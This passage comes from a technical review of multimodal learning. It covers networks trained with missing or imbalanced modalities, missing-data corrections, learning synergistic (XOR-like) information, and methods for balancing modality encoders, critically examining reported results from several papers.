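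The linear theory of Zhang and colleagues gives a similar result. If zeros replace the missing inputs, each input-output correlation shrinks in proportion to how often that input is available. For two equally useful, unrelated inputs, the time ratio is 1 + (0.9 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9. For two copies of the same input, it is 1 + (0.9 − 0.1)/0.01 = 81, because only the 1% of clips with the rare copy alone leave an error to learn from. Without those clips, the ratio would be infinite.

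The effect of the shortage also reinforces itself. The later layers give the poor video features small weights, and these weights shrink the gradient that reaches the video encoder, so the features stay poor. Zhao, Zhang and Zou (2025) call this a "vicious cycle" in *MCE*. Weighting the rare clips more heavily can make up for the missing updates, but the video encoder still sees only 1,000 different clips.

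### MCE: more training for the weak encoder

MCE weights each modality by N/n, the total number of examples divided by the number that contain that modality. In the count above, the weight is 10 for video and about 1.1 for audio. A second weight grows when a modality's Shapley value in the joint network is lower than the accuracy of a frozen unimodal network. Both weights apply to two extra losses, one for predicting the label from each encoder alone and one for reconstructing the features of hidden modalities. A third loss trains the network to predict from every available subset of inputs.

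The second weight is an imperfect test for under-training. If each input alone determines the label and a joint network has learned both perfectly, each unimodal network scores 100%. The two Shapley values sum to the joint accuracy, so each is 50%. The method would then measure a 50-point shortfall for each encoder, though neither is under-trained.

Zhao and colleagues tested MCE on four datasets, including IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, from which they used four emotions. They removed audio, language and video at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, trying every assignment of rates to inputs. The accuracies in the table are averages over all seven combinations of inputs and ten runs. The backbone is MMIN, an earlier network for missing inputs.

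| Missing audio / language / video | Backbone | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 50% / 80% | 49.7% | 60.9% |
| 20% / 80% / 50% | 56.4% | 62.1% |
| 50% / 20% / 80% | 43.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% / 80% / 20% | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| 80% / 20% / 50% | 39.0% | 63.4% |
| 80% / 50% / 20% | 33.3% | 62.6% |

The gains range from 3 to 29 points, but the backbone was unstable, with standard deviations of up to 9.5 points. In other tables, the paper also gives baseline accuracies of 52.5% and 53.9% for the first setting.

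Testing the frozen encoders gives more direct evidence. With video missing from 80% of examples, a new decoder trained on the baseline's video encoder scored 0.38, and one trained on MCE's scored 0.66. Both encoders had the same small set of clips, so much of the baseline's shortfall came from how it was trained. The paper also reports that jointly trained encoders can surpass their unimodal benchmarks, so a modality that is often missing need not lag permanently. According to the captions, however, those benchmark networks used complete data. If the same networks guided MCE's training, the method relied on information that would be unavailable with a truly incomplete dataset.

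The N/n weight, the obvious remedy because it corrects the number of updates, contributed least. In the first setting, the three extra losses raised accuracy from 53.9% to 58.9%. Adding only the N/n weight gave 59.3%, adding only the Shapley weight gave 60.5%, and adding both gave 60.9%. These runs used Adam, which may have cancelled much of the N/n weight's effect. The full method took about 12 times as long as the baseline, while a version that estimated the Shapley values by sampling took about three times as long and reached 59.0%.

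### BALM: adjusting features and gradients

BALM is an add-on for existing networks. Its first part averages each modality's features over the examples that include that modality, combines the averages into a summary, and uses the summary to multiply each feature by a factor between one and two. The second part gives each encoder a small classifier and tracks how quickly that classifier's predictions approach the joint prediction. Encoders whose predictions approach it slowly get larger gradients. An extra loss also depends on how well each small classifier's gradient aligns with the joint classifier's gradient.

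Nguyen and colleagues removed 30%, 50% and 70% of the modalities in IEMOCAP, in every order, from both the training and the test data. The table shows accuracy on six emotions for MMDFN, a network for recognising emotions in conversations. The last column compares the result with the 70.0% that MMDFN with BALM reached on complete data.

| Missing audio / language / video | MMDFN | MMDFN with BALM | Remaining gap |
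|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 50% / 70% | 63.3% | 67.3% | 2.7 points |
| 30% / 70% / 50% | 60.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 points |
| 50% / 30% / 70% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 1.3 points |
| 50% / 70% / 30% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 6.0 points |
| 70% / 30% / 50% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 2.8 points |
| 70% / 50% / 30% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 4.5 points |

The test clips are missing inputs too, so the remaining gap does not measure how weak the encoders still are. Even a perfect network would be less accurate on a clip without its words.

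More extreme missing rates gave mixed results. With 90% of the language and 10% of the other inputs missing, BALM raised the accuracy of a second network, MMGCN, from 52.7% to 58.7%, compared with 65.6% on complete data. With 90% of the video missing, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.9%. The paper reports a tiny gain in that case because it compares BALM with the average of two baselines. On CMU-MOSEI with 90% of the language missing, accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 72.6%, far below the 87.3% on complete data.

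Nguyen and colleagues also tested MCE on IEMOCAP, where it scored between 42.6% and 50.7%. These scores are well below those in the MCE paper, but the emotions, features and test conditions differed. In the same tests, plain MMGCN scored higher, between 57.8% and 64.6%. Rheude and colleagues similarly found that three specialised methods for missing modalities did not reliably beat a simple baseline on hospital data. They suggest that some methods train under unrealistic assumptions, such as starting from weights pre-trained on complete data.

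### Rare, difficult or uninformative

In these results, which modality is missing matters more than how unequal the missing rates are. GCNet, a graph network for incomplete conversations, reached 58.7% accuracy when every modality was missing half the time. It averaged the same across the six ways of assigning missing rates of 30%, 50% and 70% to the three modalities. But its accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 61.6% depending on the assignment, and was lowest when language was missing most often.

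This makes a result from *MissBench*, by the same four researchers, harder to interpret. GCNet's accuracy on CMU-MOSI fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the missing rates went from equal to unequal, with the average kept at 50%. But language was always the rarest input in these three-modality tests, so the drop could come from losing the most informative input more often.

The benchmark's tests with pairs of modalities support that reading. On IEMOCAP, GCNet's accuracy was 64.9% when audio and video were each missing from 30% of examples, and 66.2% when audio was missing from 10% and video from 50%. With video and language, accuracy fell from 77.9% when each was missing from 30% of examples to 72.5% when video was missing from 10% and language from 50%, though that drop is about as large as the variation between runs.

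A network can even make the best use of an input that was often missing during training. Nguyen and colleagues trained MMGCN with language missing from 70% of examples and video from 30%, then tested it on complete inputs. It scored 61.9% from language alone and 19.8% from video alone.

Overall accuracy also may not show whether a method has fixed the encoder for the rare modality. *REMIND* (2026) removed one modality from 80% of the records in a medical dataset. Its method raised the score by 8.5 points on records without that modality but by only 2.8 points on records with it, so most of the gain came from better use of the other inputs.

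To separate the possible causes, a researcher can take a complete dataset of 10,000 examples, delete one modality from a random 90% of them, and train a joint network. The researcher then probes the network's encoder for that modality and trains three unimodal networks for comparison. The accuracies below are invented.

| Cause of the weak encoder | Probe on the joint encoder | Unimodal, same 1,000 examples | Unimodal, all 10,000 | Unimodal, all 10,000, better encoder |
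|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect in joint training | 20% | 60% | 80% | 82% |
| Too few examples | 58% | 60% | 80% | 82% |
| Difficult input | 30% | 31% | 33% | 75% |
| Little information | 30% | 31% | 33% | 34% |

Only a better encoder, perhaps one pre-trained on other data, can help distinguish a difficult input from an uninformative one. A low score with that encoder still does not prove that the information is absent, since an even better encoder might find it. The researcher should also swap the missing rates, so that the common modality becomes the rare one. If rarity causes the weak performance, the weakness will move to the newly rare modality, but if the cause is difficulty or low information, it will stay with the original one.

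### When the reason for missing data matters

All these experiments delete inputs at random, but in real data inputs are often missing for a reason. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) report in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* that 24.5% of patients in MIMIC-IV, the hospital records that Eisenhardt and colleagues used, have no discharge note. They treat which modalities were recorded for a patient as information about that patient.

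Statisticians distinguish three cases of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if their chance of being missing is unrelated to anything else, as in the experiments above. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on recorded variables, and missing not at random if it also depends on something unrecorded.

Researchers usually judge a modality's value by comparing networks on complete cases, the examples that have every input. *ICYM²I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) uses small logical tasks such as XOR to show how this can mislead. Suppose 10,000 pairs of random bits are labeled with their XOR, and the second bit and the label are missing 20% of the time when the first bit is 0 and 80% of the time when it is 1. That leaves 4,000 complete cases with a first bit of 0 and 1,000 with a first bit of 1. The second bit equals the label only when the first bit is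 0, so it appears to predict the label with 80% accuracy, although it is right only half the time in the full data.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by giving each complete case the weight

w = 1 / P(complete | C)

where C stands for the recorded variables that affect what is missing. In the example, the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5. The 4,000 cases and the 1,000 cases then both count as 5,000, and the second bit's accuracy returns to 50%. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues came closest to the true values when they applied the weights in both training and evaluation.

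Their medical example is structural heart disease, which doctors usually diagnose with an ultrasound scan. Of 98,397 patients with an ECG and an ultrasound, only 12.79% also had a chest X-ray. Doctors do not order X-rays at random, so these patients may not represent everyone at risk. The information unique to the X-ray fell from about 5% of the total on complete cases to 1.8% after weighting, and Wen and colleagues cite this fall.

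However, the unique information was about 0.01 bits in both analyses. Its share fell because the estimated redundancy rose from 0.10 to 0.48 bits. The corrected total of about 0.57 bits is also implausibly high. About 21% of the patients had the disease, so the uncertainty about it was only 0.73 bits, and the joint network was far from resolving most of that. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a random patient with the disease above one without it, was 0.83. The ECG-only network's AUROC was 0.82, and this small difference is better evidence that the X-ray adds little.

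The correction assumes that data are missing at random. If doctors ordered X-rays for patients who looked breathless but nobody recorded the breathlessness, the weights would be wrong and nothing in the data would show the error. The correction also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of a complete record. *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) notes that brain scans in ADNI, an Alzheimer's study, are often missing for patients with advanced dementia because of enrollment restrictions. If the study scanned no such patients at all, weighting could not correct for their absence.

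Whether to correct at all depends on how people will use the network. Choi and colleagues want to know how useful a modality would be if everyone had it, for example to decide whether to order more X-rays. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a different goal, attributed to Sperrin and colleagues, of predicting well from the incomplete data the network will receive. That goal favours training with the same pattern of missing inputs as in use, sometimes with an added indicator of which ones are absent. If doctors keep ordering X-rays for the same kinds of patients, a network trained this way can rely on the ECG for most people without any fault in its training.

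## When the answer exists only in the combination

In an XOR task, reading one input well does not lower the loss at all. Neither input is therefore easier to lean on.

A network can still fail at such a task, but not because one input is more useful than the other. It will rely more on one input only if something else in the training data makes that input predictive by itself, such as other examples that can be answered from that input alone, or a cue in it that happens to occur with the label.

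### Why neither input gets ahead

Linear networks cannot learn XOR, but nonlinear ones can, and their weights on the two inputs then tend to grow together. Let the bits x₁ and x₂ be +1 or −1, and take a neuron that squares its weighted sum:

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The product x₁x₂ is the XOR signal, and the neuron carries it only if both weights are nonzero. While the weights are small and have the same sign, each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant. If the weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second has reached 0.098 by the time the first reaches 0.1. An early lead shrinks here, whereas it widened in the three-layer linear branches.

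Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn XOR through ordinary training. The inputs are lists of d random bits, the label is the XOR of two of them, and the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than d. In the first phase of training, the neurons learn separately, and a few come to respond mainly to the two relevant bits. The output weights of those few then grow until they dominate the network's output. All the bits enter through the same layer, so the proof does not cover a network with a separate encoder for each modality.

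### XOR examples among easier ones

*SynIB* tests what happens when XOR examples are a minority. Each of the two inputs is a list of 32 numbers, divided into blocks. In some examples, a block of the first input gives the label. In others, each input has a block that gives the label. In the rest, the synergistic examples, each input holds one bit and the label is the XOR of the two. All other blocks contain noise, and the network gets no indication of which kind of example it has received.

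In a dataset where 45% of examples could be answered from the first input alone, 45% from either input, and 10% only from the XOR of the two, a network with ordinary training reached 94.4% accuracy overall but 50.1% on the XOR examples, so it must have been right on about 99% of the others. As in the earlier mixture of ordinary and sarcastic clips, a network that ignored one input could still score 95%.

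The researchers also tried a spurious cue. Every label was now the XOR of two bits, one in each input, but during training six numbers in the first input also pointed to the label. A parameter β set the cue's strength, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the cue fully determines the label). At test time, the cue always pointed to the same label, so a network that relied on it was right half the time. With ordinary training, test accuracy fell to chance once β reached 0.6. At that strength, combining all six numbers would predict about 97% of the training labels correctly. The XOR rule was slightly more reliable, but the cue was much simpler.

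As in the coloured-digit experiment of Wu and colleagues, nothing in the training data showed that the cue would fail. The researchers also used only 300 training examples, to give the shortcut a real chance. The experiment shows how a network can learn to rely on one input in an XOR task, but it probably exaggerates how often this happens.

### Strong gradients and memorised answers

One explanation for the failure in the mixed data is that gradients from the easy examples cancel those from the XOR examples. *SynIB* tests this with the neural tangent kernel, which compares the gradients of different examples. For each kind of example g, the researchers multiplied each example's error by the gradient of the network's output and added the results into one update direction, v_g. They then calculated

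λ_g = |v_g|² / (sum of squared errors in g)

cos(g, h) = (v_g · v_h) / (|v_g| |v_h|)

The first quantity measures how strongly errors of one kind move the weights. The second is negative if two kinds of example pull the weights in opposing directions. The XOR examples had the largest λ, and the cosines stayed near zero or slightly positive. The loss on the XOR examples fell to zero in training but rose on validation data. The network had memorised the roughly 180 XOR examples instead of learning the rule.

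Du and colleagues' explanation, that the first modality leaves too little error for the second to learn from, does not fit this result. Each example had only one kind of cue, so solving the easy examples did not reduce the error on the XOR examples. The explanation fits the spurious cue much better, because there the cue and the XOR bits occurred in the same examples. At full strength, the cue alone let the network fit the training set within the first epoch.

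This may explain why the paper attributes the failure to memorisation in one place and to learning single-input shortcuts first in another. Each of its two experiments seems to show one of these mechanisms. Real data could produce both, since a sarcastic clip may be rare and also contain a cue in the words.

The paper acknowledges limits to the kernel analysis. It describes each step of training, not the whole course. λ partly reflects the size of the errors and the frequency of each kind of example. The different cues also sit in separate blocks, which pushes the cosines towards zero. The rise in validation loss is better evidence for memorisation because it does not depend on any of these assumptions.

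### Penalising confidence when an input is masked

The remedy in *SynIB* follows from the definition of synergy. If an answer depends on both inputs, the network should become unsure when part of one is hidden. The training loss is

L = (cross-entropy with both inputs) + λ Σᵢ KL(prediction with input i masked ‖ even odds)

λ is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a 50/50 prediction and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. Masking replaces some of an input's numbers with noise. A network that computes XOR loses its confidence when one of the bits is masked, so its penalty is zero, while a network that has memorised an example from irrelevant numbers stays confident and is penalised.

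The best mask would hide exactly the numbers that matter only in combination with the other input. In the artificial data, the researchers know which numbers these are. For other data, they can mask at random or learn the mask by searching for the smallest set of numbers whose removal ruins a prediction from one input, then masking all the others. The table gives accuracy on the XOR examples.

| Training | Mixed data, 10% XOR | Spurious cue, β = 1 |
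|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty, random mask | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Penalty, learned mask | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Penalty, ideal mask | 0.91 | 1.00 |

On the mixed data, the learned mask also raised overall accuracy to 98.3%. Adding masked copies of the examples to the training set without the penalty helped little, so the gain came from penalizing misplaced confidence, not just from showing the network incomplete inputs. The comparison in the last column is less controlled, because the ordinary network used a learning rate about 30 times as high and stronger weight decay.

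The formula also penalises a network for staying confident when part of the second input is masked, even when the first input alone determines the label. Suppose both masked versions of such an example keep the useful cue. With the weight of 10 used in these experiments, the loss is then lowest when the network gives the correct label a probability of only about 52%. The top answer is still right, so accuracy hardly falls, but the probability no longer reflects how sure the network should be.

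### Ironic clips and other real data

To test the method on something closer to real data, the researchers built ironic clips from CREMA-D. They replaced the voice in some clips with one whose emotion contradicts the face, such as a sad voice with a happy face, and labelled these clips "irony", a seventh class. The irony rate is the number of ironic clips divided by the average size of an original class. The table gives F1 scores for the irony class on a scale of 0 to 100. MCR is an earlier method for balancing modalities.

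| Irony rate | Average of unimodal predictions | Ordinary joint network | MCR | Masking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 14.1 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 21.7 |
| 1.0 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 31.6 | 35.3 |
| 2.0 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 53.0 |

The penalty helps when irony is rare, but its advantage disappears when irony is common. Even the advantage at low rates is uncertain, because at a rate of 0.1 each test set contains only about 15 ironic clips and the MCR score has a standard deviation of 12.2. The paper says its method beats every balancing method at every rate, but MCR is slightly ahead in the last row.

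This task is also easier than XOR, although neither the face nor the voice alone reveals irony. Suppose each emotion gets one point if the face shows it and one if the voice does, while irony always gets 1.5 points. The correct emotion then scores highest when face and voice match, with two points, and irony scores highest when they contradict each other, because no emotion gets more than one. A network that only adds up the evidence can therefore solve the task, which may be why the plain methods catch up once they have enough examples.

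*SynIB* uses four existing datasets and scores methods on the test examples that every unimodal network gets wrong. On these examples, the penalty with a learned mask beat the best alternative by 7.8 points on MUStARD, 3.6 on UR-Funny and about one on Hateful Memes, a set of captioned pictures. Four balancing methods gave less consistent gains.

However, all four tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would be right on about half of the examples that every unimodal network gets wrong. The best scores on these examples were 52.9% on MUStARD, 48.9% on Hateful Memes, 37.2% on CMU-MOSI and 22.8% on UR-Funny. The examples include mislabelled and untypical ones as well as those that need both inputs. A joint network that has learned the same patterns as the unimodal networks will make the same mistakes. The scores measure how often its answers differ from theirs, which is only indirect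 evidence of synergy.

### Only pairs teach the combination

If networks memorise rare XOR examples, it matters how many they need before they learn the rule. Ma and Narayanan measured this by varying the pairing fraction

p = 2n / (D₁ + D₂)

where n is the number of complete pairs, and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of examples containing each modality. With 10,000 images, 10,000 recordings and 2,500 pairs, p is 0.25. They kept D₁, D₂ and the number of training steps fixed while p changed. More pairing therefore means fewer labels, because 10,000 images and 10,000 recordings make 20,000 labelled examples when none are paired and 10,000 when all are.

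In their digit task, a picture shows four handwritten digits and a recording contains four spoken ones. The label also has four digits, one for each part of the decomposition.

| Digit of the label | What determines it | Data that can teach it |
|---|---|---|
| First | First digit in the picture | Any example with a picture |
| Second | Second digit in the recording | Any example with a recording |
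| Third | Third digit, the same in both | Either |
| Fourth | Last digit of the sum of the two fourth digits | Complete pairs only |

If the fourth digits are 7 and 8, for example, the fourth digit of the label is 5. With only the 7, all ten answers are equally likely. Ma and Narayanan randomly made 10% of the labels wrong, which leaves 1.76 nats of information to learn in each position.

The results matched the table. With 8,000 pictures and 8,000 recordings, adding 24,000 unpaired examples lowered the average loss from 1.26 to 1.10, but the loss on the fourth digit did not fall. On VQA, where synergy is small, adding 124,000 unpaired questions lowered the loss by 0.92 nats when the network had 128 pairs and by 1.20 nats when it had about 4,000.

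The third task, NLVR2, is the closest of the three to a natural XOR task. The task is to determine whether a sentence comparing two photographs is true. Networks given only the photographs or only the sentence stay at chance. Ma and Narayanan fine-tuned the pre-trained LXMERT and found that unpaired examples did not help at all.

### A threshold before learning starts

In the digit task and on NLVR2, the loss on synergistic information stayed at chance until the network had enough pairs, and only then began to fall. For the digits, Ma and Narayanan propose the threshold

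n* = max(2,900, 40,000/k)

where k is the number of passes through the data. With 10 passes, a network needs 4,000 pairs. With 20 or more, repetition no longer helps and the threshold stays at 2,900.

The 2,900 pairs that the formula predicts are therefore a minimum, and other runs in the same paper needed far more. With 32,000 pictures, 32,000 recordings and 40 training passes, accuracy on the fourth digit rose above chance at 16,000 pairs for a simple fully connected network, 24,000 for a transformer and 32,000 for a convolutional network. The threshold depends on the encoder and the training set-up as well as the task.

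The researchers describe the threshold on NLVR2 as a random quantity with a median of 2,552 pairs, and their fitted curve puts it between 1,000 and 6,600 pairs for about two thirds of runs. Some runs never did better than chance, and these were more common when there were few pairs. Each network either learned to combine the photographs with the sentence or learned nothing useful from either, so the failures don't look like modality imbalance.

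These thresholds apply to ordinary training, and other training methods can learn the rule from less data. With the masking penalty, the networks in *SynIB* reached 89% accuracy on XOR after training on only about 180 examples, while ordinary training on the same examples stayed at chance. That task was much simpler than reading digits or comparing photographs.

Ma and Narayanan turn their results into a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the amount of data:

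L = E + L_R + L_U1 + L_U2 + L_S

E is the loss that remains with unlimited data for a given network. The next three terms cover redundant information and the information unique to each input, and they fall steadily as the relevant data increase. The synergy term depends only on the number of pairs:

L_S = B / (1 + (n/n*)^γ)

Here B is the synergy loss with no pairs, and γ sets how sharply learning starts. If γ were 3, the loss would be 89% of B at half the threshold number of pairs and 11% of B at twice the threshold.

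To test the law, Ma and Narayanan fitted it to runs in which fewer than half of the examples were paired, then used it to predict the loss when all were paired. The average error was 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best of six formulas adapted from earlier work. Most of the difference came from the digit task, where the errors were 3.3% and 20.4%. The researchers had designed that task around the same four terms. The 3.2% is also the lowest average error among 16 versions of the law; the highest was 11.1%. When predicting the loss with more data, the same version had an average error of 4.5%, against 5.1% for the best earlier formula.

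The law also helps decide which data to collect. If pairs cost two or three times as much as unpaired examples, the best purchase according to the law is a mixture of both for the digits and VQA. For NLVR2, it is pairs alone.

### Does imbalance keep networks from learning synergy?

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, offer an explanation other than memorisation. They argue that a network that relies too heavily on one modality uses what that modality can supply alone and overlooks what only the combination reveals. If so, imbalance causes the failure to learn synergy, and reducing the imbalance should help.

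Their method, MSCR, adds two penalties to MCR. The first, the anti-dominance penalty, shuffles one input's features among the examples in a batch, measures how far the prediction moves, and penalises large movements, mainly for the input that matters most. The second applies when the joint prediction does not beat the average of the unimodal predictions by a set margin:

max(0, m + ℓ_joint − ℓ_average)

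Here ℓ is the loss of each prediction, and the margin m is 0.04 or 0.05. Both penalties act only on the layers that combine the inputs, and mostly on examples that no unimodal predictor can answer.

The first penalty works against learning XOR, because a network that has learned XOR must change its answer whenever one bit changes and is therefore highly sensitive to shuffling either input. The masking penalty in *SynIB* encourages this sensitivity by training the network to become unsure when an input is damaged. Chen and colleagues concede that lower sensitivity does not guarantee synergy, which is why they add the second penalty. Their anti-dominance penalty has a small weight, so it would not stop a network from learning XOR.

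MSCR was more accurate than MCR in all nine settings tested, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. The gains were larger in "conditional recovery", the joint network's accuracy on examples that all of its unimodal predictors get wrong. For text and video on CMU-MOSI, recovery rose from 4.85% with MCR to 34.35% with MSCR. The two figures can cover different examples, since each network has its own unimodal predictors.

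Most of these networks could not have learned XOR, because their default fusion step adds a score from each modality, like the late-fusion network that could not detect sarcasm in the imagined example. Much of the recovery may therefore come from adding up weak evidence better. When Chen and colleagues replaced the fusion step with a transformer, MCR's recovery on CREMA-D rose from 10.1% to 15.7%, and MSCR still did better, at 21.4%. So the network's design caused part of the problem, and the training method made a further difference.

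The results do not show that imbalance causes the failure. MCR balances the modalities, yet its recovery was at most 10.9% with the default fusion step, so balance was not enough, as *SynIB* also argues. The anti-dominance penalty alone raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points in the seven settings tested, but the paper does not report its effect on recovery. The amount of synergy in each of the five datasets is unknown.

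Tang and colleagues also connect competition with synergy. They train each encoder separately, pause the one that is ahead, and start joint training when an estimate of synergy peaks. This improved results on real datasets by 7.7% on average. But separate training could not help on pure XOR, because neither input alone predicts the label.

*SPICE* (Singh, Cao and Liu, 2026) presents redundant examples first, then unique ones, then synergistic ones, on the premise that a network may need to read each input well before it can learn interactions. Ma and Narayanan found no advantage in leaving the pairs until last. In their digit task, the synergy loss fell by 0.60 nats when pairs and unpaired examples were mixed throughout, but by only 0.15 nats when the pairs came last. When the pairs came first, the network learned the fourth digit and then forgot it. Their experiment differs from SPICE, which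 keeps the earlier examples when it adds new ones.

One result suggests that easy information can delay synergy even when neither modality dominates. When Ma and Narayanan gave the fourth digit more weight in the loss, its threshold fell from about 40,000 pairs at a quarter of the total loss to 20,000 at half and 12,000 at three quarters. The digit task treats picture and sound alike, so neither dominated. However, a larger weight also strengthens the gradient for the fourth digit, so the result does not prove that the other digits were delaying it.

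A decisive experiment could take the mixed data in *SynIB*, which has 180 XOR examples and 1,620 easy ones, and train ordinary networks on three altered versions of it.

| Change to the training data | If synergy accuracy rises well above chance | If it stays at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the easy examples | Easy examples were in the way | Too few XOR examples |
| Let each input settle half of the easy examples | Dominance of one input was in the way | Dominance was not the main cause |
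| Keep the easy examples and add many more XOR examples | Too few XOR examples | The network or its training is unsuitable |

The second version is the direct test of Chen and colleagues' claim, because it keeps the easy examples but removes the first input's advantage. *SynIB* already provides evidence on the first version. It varied the mixture and found that ordinary networks became much less accurate as XOR examples replaced easy ones. This result and the rising validation loss make memorisation the better-supported explanation for these artificial data. When an easy cue and a synergistic cue occur in the same example, the spurious-cue experiment favours a view closer to that of Chen and colleagues.

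### Training without labels

Networks can also miss synergy when no label favours either input. Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, rewards what the two inputs share. *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) tested this on Dufumier and colleagues' task of recognising whether a texture and a colour form a listed pair. A linear classifier on features from ordinary contrastive training scored 50.0%, which is chance. With features from the same kind of training, the score was 100% on a companion test of redundant information.

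SynCo uses a linear function to predict the network's combined features from its separate features for each input, and subtracts this prediction from the combined features. It applies an extra contrastive loss to the remainder. SynCo scored 77.6%, compared with 71.6% for CoMM, the method it builds on. The remainder alone scored 87.2%, and the separate features stayed at 50%.

Despite that last figure, the separate features do contain the necessary information about texture and colour. A linear classifier can only add up evidence from the two images, so it cannot check whether a texture and a colour belong together. When Yarici and AlRegib replaced it with a small transformer, the prediction from the separate features scored 71.5%.

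## Whether balancing the modalities improves the network

If a network loses accuracy because it underuses one modality, training that corrects the underuse should restore that accuracy. Methods for balancing modalities therefore also test whether underuse caused the loss. Most of them also change something else, such as the learning rate or the amount of noise in training, which can raise accuracy by itself. A higher joint score is stronger evidence that underuse was the cause if the encoder for the underused modality has also improved.

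### Four ways to intervene

Modality dropout, which Neverova and colleagues applied to gesture recognition in 2016, gives a neglected encoder more error to learn from. Once the emotion network has learned the voice, the video encoder receives an error of only about 0.01 per clip. If training blanks the audio in a fifth of the clips, the error in those clips is about 0.83, which raises the average to about 0.17. Dropout can therefore repair an under-trained encoder, though it lowered accuracy in the task with complementary parts. A variant called OPM drops features mainly from the modality that is ahead.

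Gradient modulation slows down the encoder that is ahead. In OGM-GE, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2022, each modality's part of the late-fusion score produces its own probabilities. The method adds up the probability that each part gives to the correct label over a batch of clips. For the audio encoder, it then calculates

ρ = (sum for audio) / (sum for video)

k = 1 − tanh(α·ρ) if ρ > 1, otherwise k = 1

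and multiplies the encoder's gradient by k. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength of the effect. If audio gives the correct emotion a probability of 0.6 on average and video gives it 0.3, then ρ = 2. With α = 0.5, the audio encoder learns at 24% of its normal speed while the video encoder continues at full speed. The training error then shrinks more slowly, which leaves the video encoder more to learn from. Smaller gradients also vary less from batch to batch, and this random variation seems to help networks generalise. As Huang and Wei explain, the "GE" part of the method adds Gaussian noise to make up for the loss.

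OGM-GE does not distinguish between a modality that is behind because training neglected it and one that is behind because it contains little information. When the camera points at a blank wall, the probability predicted from video for the right emotion never exceeds one in six. Once the probability predicted from audio reaches 0.9, ρ is 5.4 and OGM-GE slows the audio encoder's training to about 1% of its normal speed, although the video encoder has nothing to learn.

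Another approach gives each encoder its own classifier and loss, in addition to the joint loss. The video loss does not shrink when the network learns the voice, so the video encoder still has an error to learn from. However, the joint loss and the video loss can pull the same weights in opposite directions. Wei and Hu's MMPareto (2024) therefore looks for an update that reduces both losses.

Suppose that for two weights the joint gradient is (4, 1) and the video gradient is (−1, 1). Their sum is (3, 2), and a small step against it would lower the joint loss but raise the video loss. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0, 1), which is 0.2 times the joint gradient plus 0.8 times the video gradient. A small step against (0, 1) lowers both losses. This vector is much shorter than the sum, so the method also enlarges the step.

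The fourth method, MCR (Kontras et al., 2025), treats the modalities as players in a game, each trying to increase its own contribution to the prediction. It estimates a modality's contribution by shuffling that modality's features among the examples and measuring how much the predictions change. This change approximates the information that the modality adds to the other, which is U₁ + S for the first modality.

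Chen and colleagues found that MCR outperformed OGM on three datasets, scoring 85.1% against 82.4% on CREMA-D, 87.4% against 79.7% on AVE, a set of audio-video events, and 52.9% against 51.8% on UCF. They then replaced all of MCR's own terms with their two MSCR penalties, one of which discourages the dominant input from changing the prediction too much. This version scored 85.3%, 86.8% and 52.7% on the same datasets. Two quite different rules about each input's influence gave nearly the same accuracy, so the gain may not depend on either rule.

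### Seventeen methods on seven datasets

Xu and colleagues re-implemented 17 balancing methods in one toolkit. On each dataset, every method used the same encoders and training schedule. The table gives the accuracy of some of these methods in percent. BalancedAV is an audio-video dataset whose modalities are more balanced than those of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Best unimodal | Plain joint | OPM | OGM | MMPareto | Best of the 17 |
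|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds | 55.1 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 74.6 | 74.6 (MMPareto) |
| CREMA-D | 59.4 | 65.5 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 80.0 | 80.0 (MMPareto) |
| UCF101 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 85.3 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 86.9 (AMCo) |
| Food101 | 86.2 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.2 (MBSD) |
| CMU-MOSEI | 80.6 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 (MMPareto) |
| BalancedAV | 65.3 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 75.5 (AGM) |
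| VGG-Sound | 41.3 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 51.6 (UMT) |

Of the 116 results for balancing methods, 110 are higher than those of plain joint training. The plain networks had therefore probably lost some joint accuracy, even on the six datasets where they beat the best unimodal network. On CMU-MOSEI, where the plain network was worse than the text-only network, only three methods beat text alone. Most of the others recovered some of the accuracy that joint training had lost but gained nothing from the extra inputs.

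The gain depends on the method. OGM added between 0.2 and 2.3 points, and MMPareto between 1.2 and 14.5. On VGG-Sound, the best method was UMT, which trains each encoder to copy the features of a unimodal network. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that the joint network's video encoder was far worse on that dataset than one trained alone.

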